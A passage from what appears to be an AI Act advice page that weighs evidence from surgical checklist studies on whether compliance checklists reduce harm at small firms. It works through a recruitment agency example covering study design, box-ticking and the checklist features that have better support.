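| TESSA, the chatbot for advice on the AI Act | Answers to 100 questions | Quality of advice |

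None of these studies measured harm to affected people before and after a small deployer adopted an AI checklist. The experiments on human reviewers measured decisions, but they varied the AI's advice and did not test a checklist. A supplier or consultant who says that a checklist reduces harm should therefore have to produce a study that counted harm, not just evidence of satisfied users or completed forms.

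### What a proper test would need

A study of this kind would be feasible for recruitment, because two recruiters can decide afterwards whether a rejected applicant met the written criteria. Suppose that 6% of rejected applicants were qualified before the agency introduced its checks, and the owner wants to know whether the checks halved that share. A standard calculation gives about 750 rejections from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change:

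n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.03² ≈ 750

The agency rejects about 200 people a week, so it would need roughly four weeks of rejections from before the checks and four from after them. If it is still allowed to keep the older applications, it can take the earlier group from its files. At three minutes each, the 1,500 applications would take each reader 75 hours. The readers should not know which period an application comes from, or they may look harder for mistakes in the earlier applications.

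The real number would be higher because applicants for the same vacancy are not independent cases. The agency would also face the main weakness of the eight-hospital study, because if the supplier improved the tool in the same month, the owner couldn't tell whether the update or the checks had changed the results.

A recruiters' association could do better by copying the Norwegian design. It could draw lots to decide when each of 20 member agencies would start the checks, then compare those that had started with those still waiting. An update to a tool they all shared would affect both groups, so it would be less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the checks. The association could also have someone observe a few of the Friday checks, which would help show whether a disappointing result came from agencies not doing them.

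### Box-ticking and false assurance

Critics of checklists object that people learn to complete the form instead of doing the work, and that everyone else then takes the completed form as proof that the work was done. Defenders reply that even a modest list is better than having no procedure, which is the usual alternative in a small firm.

The evidence supports the first half of the objection quite well. The Danish staff recorded nearly twice as many items as they completed aloud. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect use without a clear improvement for patients. They had to publish their figures, so a low number could embarrass them, and an inaccurately high one was hard to detect. A regulator or client who asks a recruitment agency for the percentage of checks completed would create the same incentive to report high figures.

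The surgical studies didn't measure false assurance, meaning whether teams became careless about other things because they had a checklist. At the agency, the owner might decide after eight Fridays without a failure that the recruiters no longer need to read every rejection. That decision would be debatable if Ines had really read all 160 applications. If she had ticked half of them without reading them, the agency would have given up a working safeguard because of a false record, and applicants would be worse off than if the check had never existed.

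Results from Norway give the defenders' reply some support. Complications fell clearly there even when researchers counted every operation, including those with incomplete checklists. This figure is more relevant to small firms than the one for full use, because few of them will use a checklist perfectly. But a firm that downloads a template and files it is not doing anything comparable to the Norwegian staff, who used the whole list in almost three quarters of operations, after standard lectures and with researchers following the results.

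Defenders also can't assume that a checklist does no harm. In Ontario, the odds of a complication after day surgery were about two and a half times as high after hospitals introduced the surgical checklist. This may well be a statistical accident, because Urbach and colleagues examined many subgroups and relied on administrative records. No obvious mechanism links a checklist to such an increase, but the data still don't prove that checklists are harmless.

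Whether a checklist helps also depends on what it replaces. A recruitment agency that has never looked at a rejected application will learn something from reading 20. But if its recruiters already discuss difficult cases over lunch, the agency could be worse off replacing those conversations with a form that each recruiter completes alone.

The agency can reduce box-ticking by comparing Ines's spreadsheet with data that her work already produces. If the candidate database logs when someone opens a file, the office manager can choose one Friday a month and check whether Ines opened the 20 applications she listed. Ines should know about these checks. Opening a file doesn't prove that she read it, but opening 20 within two minutes would show that she didn't. If she missed some, the owner should first assume that an hour is too short or that other work got in the way, because a recruiter who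 expects punishment will learn to open the files without reading them.

"Not done" also has to be an acceptable entry. If the spreadsheet allows only "pass" and "fail", a recruiter who was too ill or busy to do the check has to leave a gap or invent a result. The owner would learn more from a "not done" with a reason and a new date than from a column of nothing but passes.

### Features with better support

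The more successful surgical programmes shared several features, but researchers mostly tested those features together, so the evidence is stronger for the combination than for any single feature. For AI, nearly all of the evidence is inferred from surgery.

| Feature | Evidence in surgery | Evidence for AI checks |
|---|---|---|
| An item leads to an action known to prevent harm | Shown for antibiotics, which more patients received correctly; other changes happened at the same time | Inferred |
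| Staff use the whole list | Suggested by the results in Norway and the Netherlands; patients also differed | Inferred |
| People say the items aloud during a fixed pause | Part of the successful programmes, but not tested separately | Inferred |
| Training and committed leaders | Suggested by the large effects in studies with team training and by fuller use where surgeons supported the list | Inferred |
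| The list fits local work | The eight hospitals and the Norwegian trial adapted it, but did not test the adaptation separately | Supported by practitioners' opinions |
| Someone compares records with real use | Shown that records can be badly wrong; not shown that checking them improves results | Inferred |

Holding a training session is not enough, since 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals ran an education programme or something similar. The agency would probably gain more from watching each recruiter do the Friday check once, with real applications, than from a presentation about why checks matter.

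The wording of a checklist may matter less than owners expect. Most Ontario hospitals used a Canadian version of the checklist, while a few used the WHO's or wrote their own, and Urbach and colleagues found no substantial difference between them. This is only weak evidence that wording is unimportant, because the overall effect was so small that one version had little room to do better than another.

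If the agency has time for only a few checks, it should keep those that can lead a particular person to act. Ines can put an applicant back on the shortlist, and the office manager can take down a chatbot that no longer identifies itself as AI. The agency can start by dropping a quarterly check that the AI policy has the right date on its cover.
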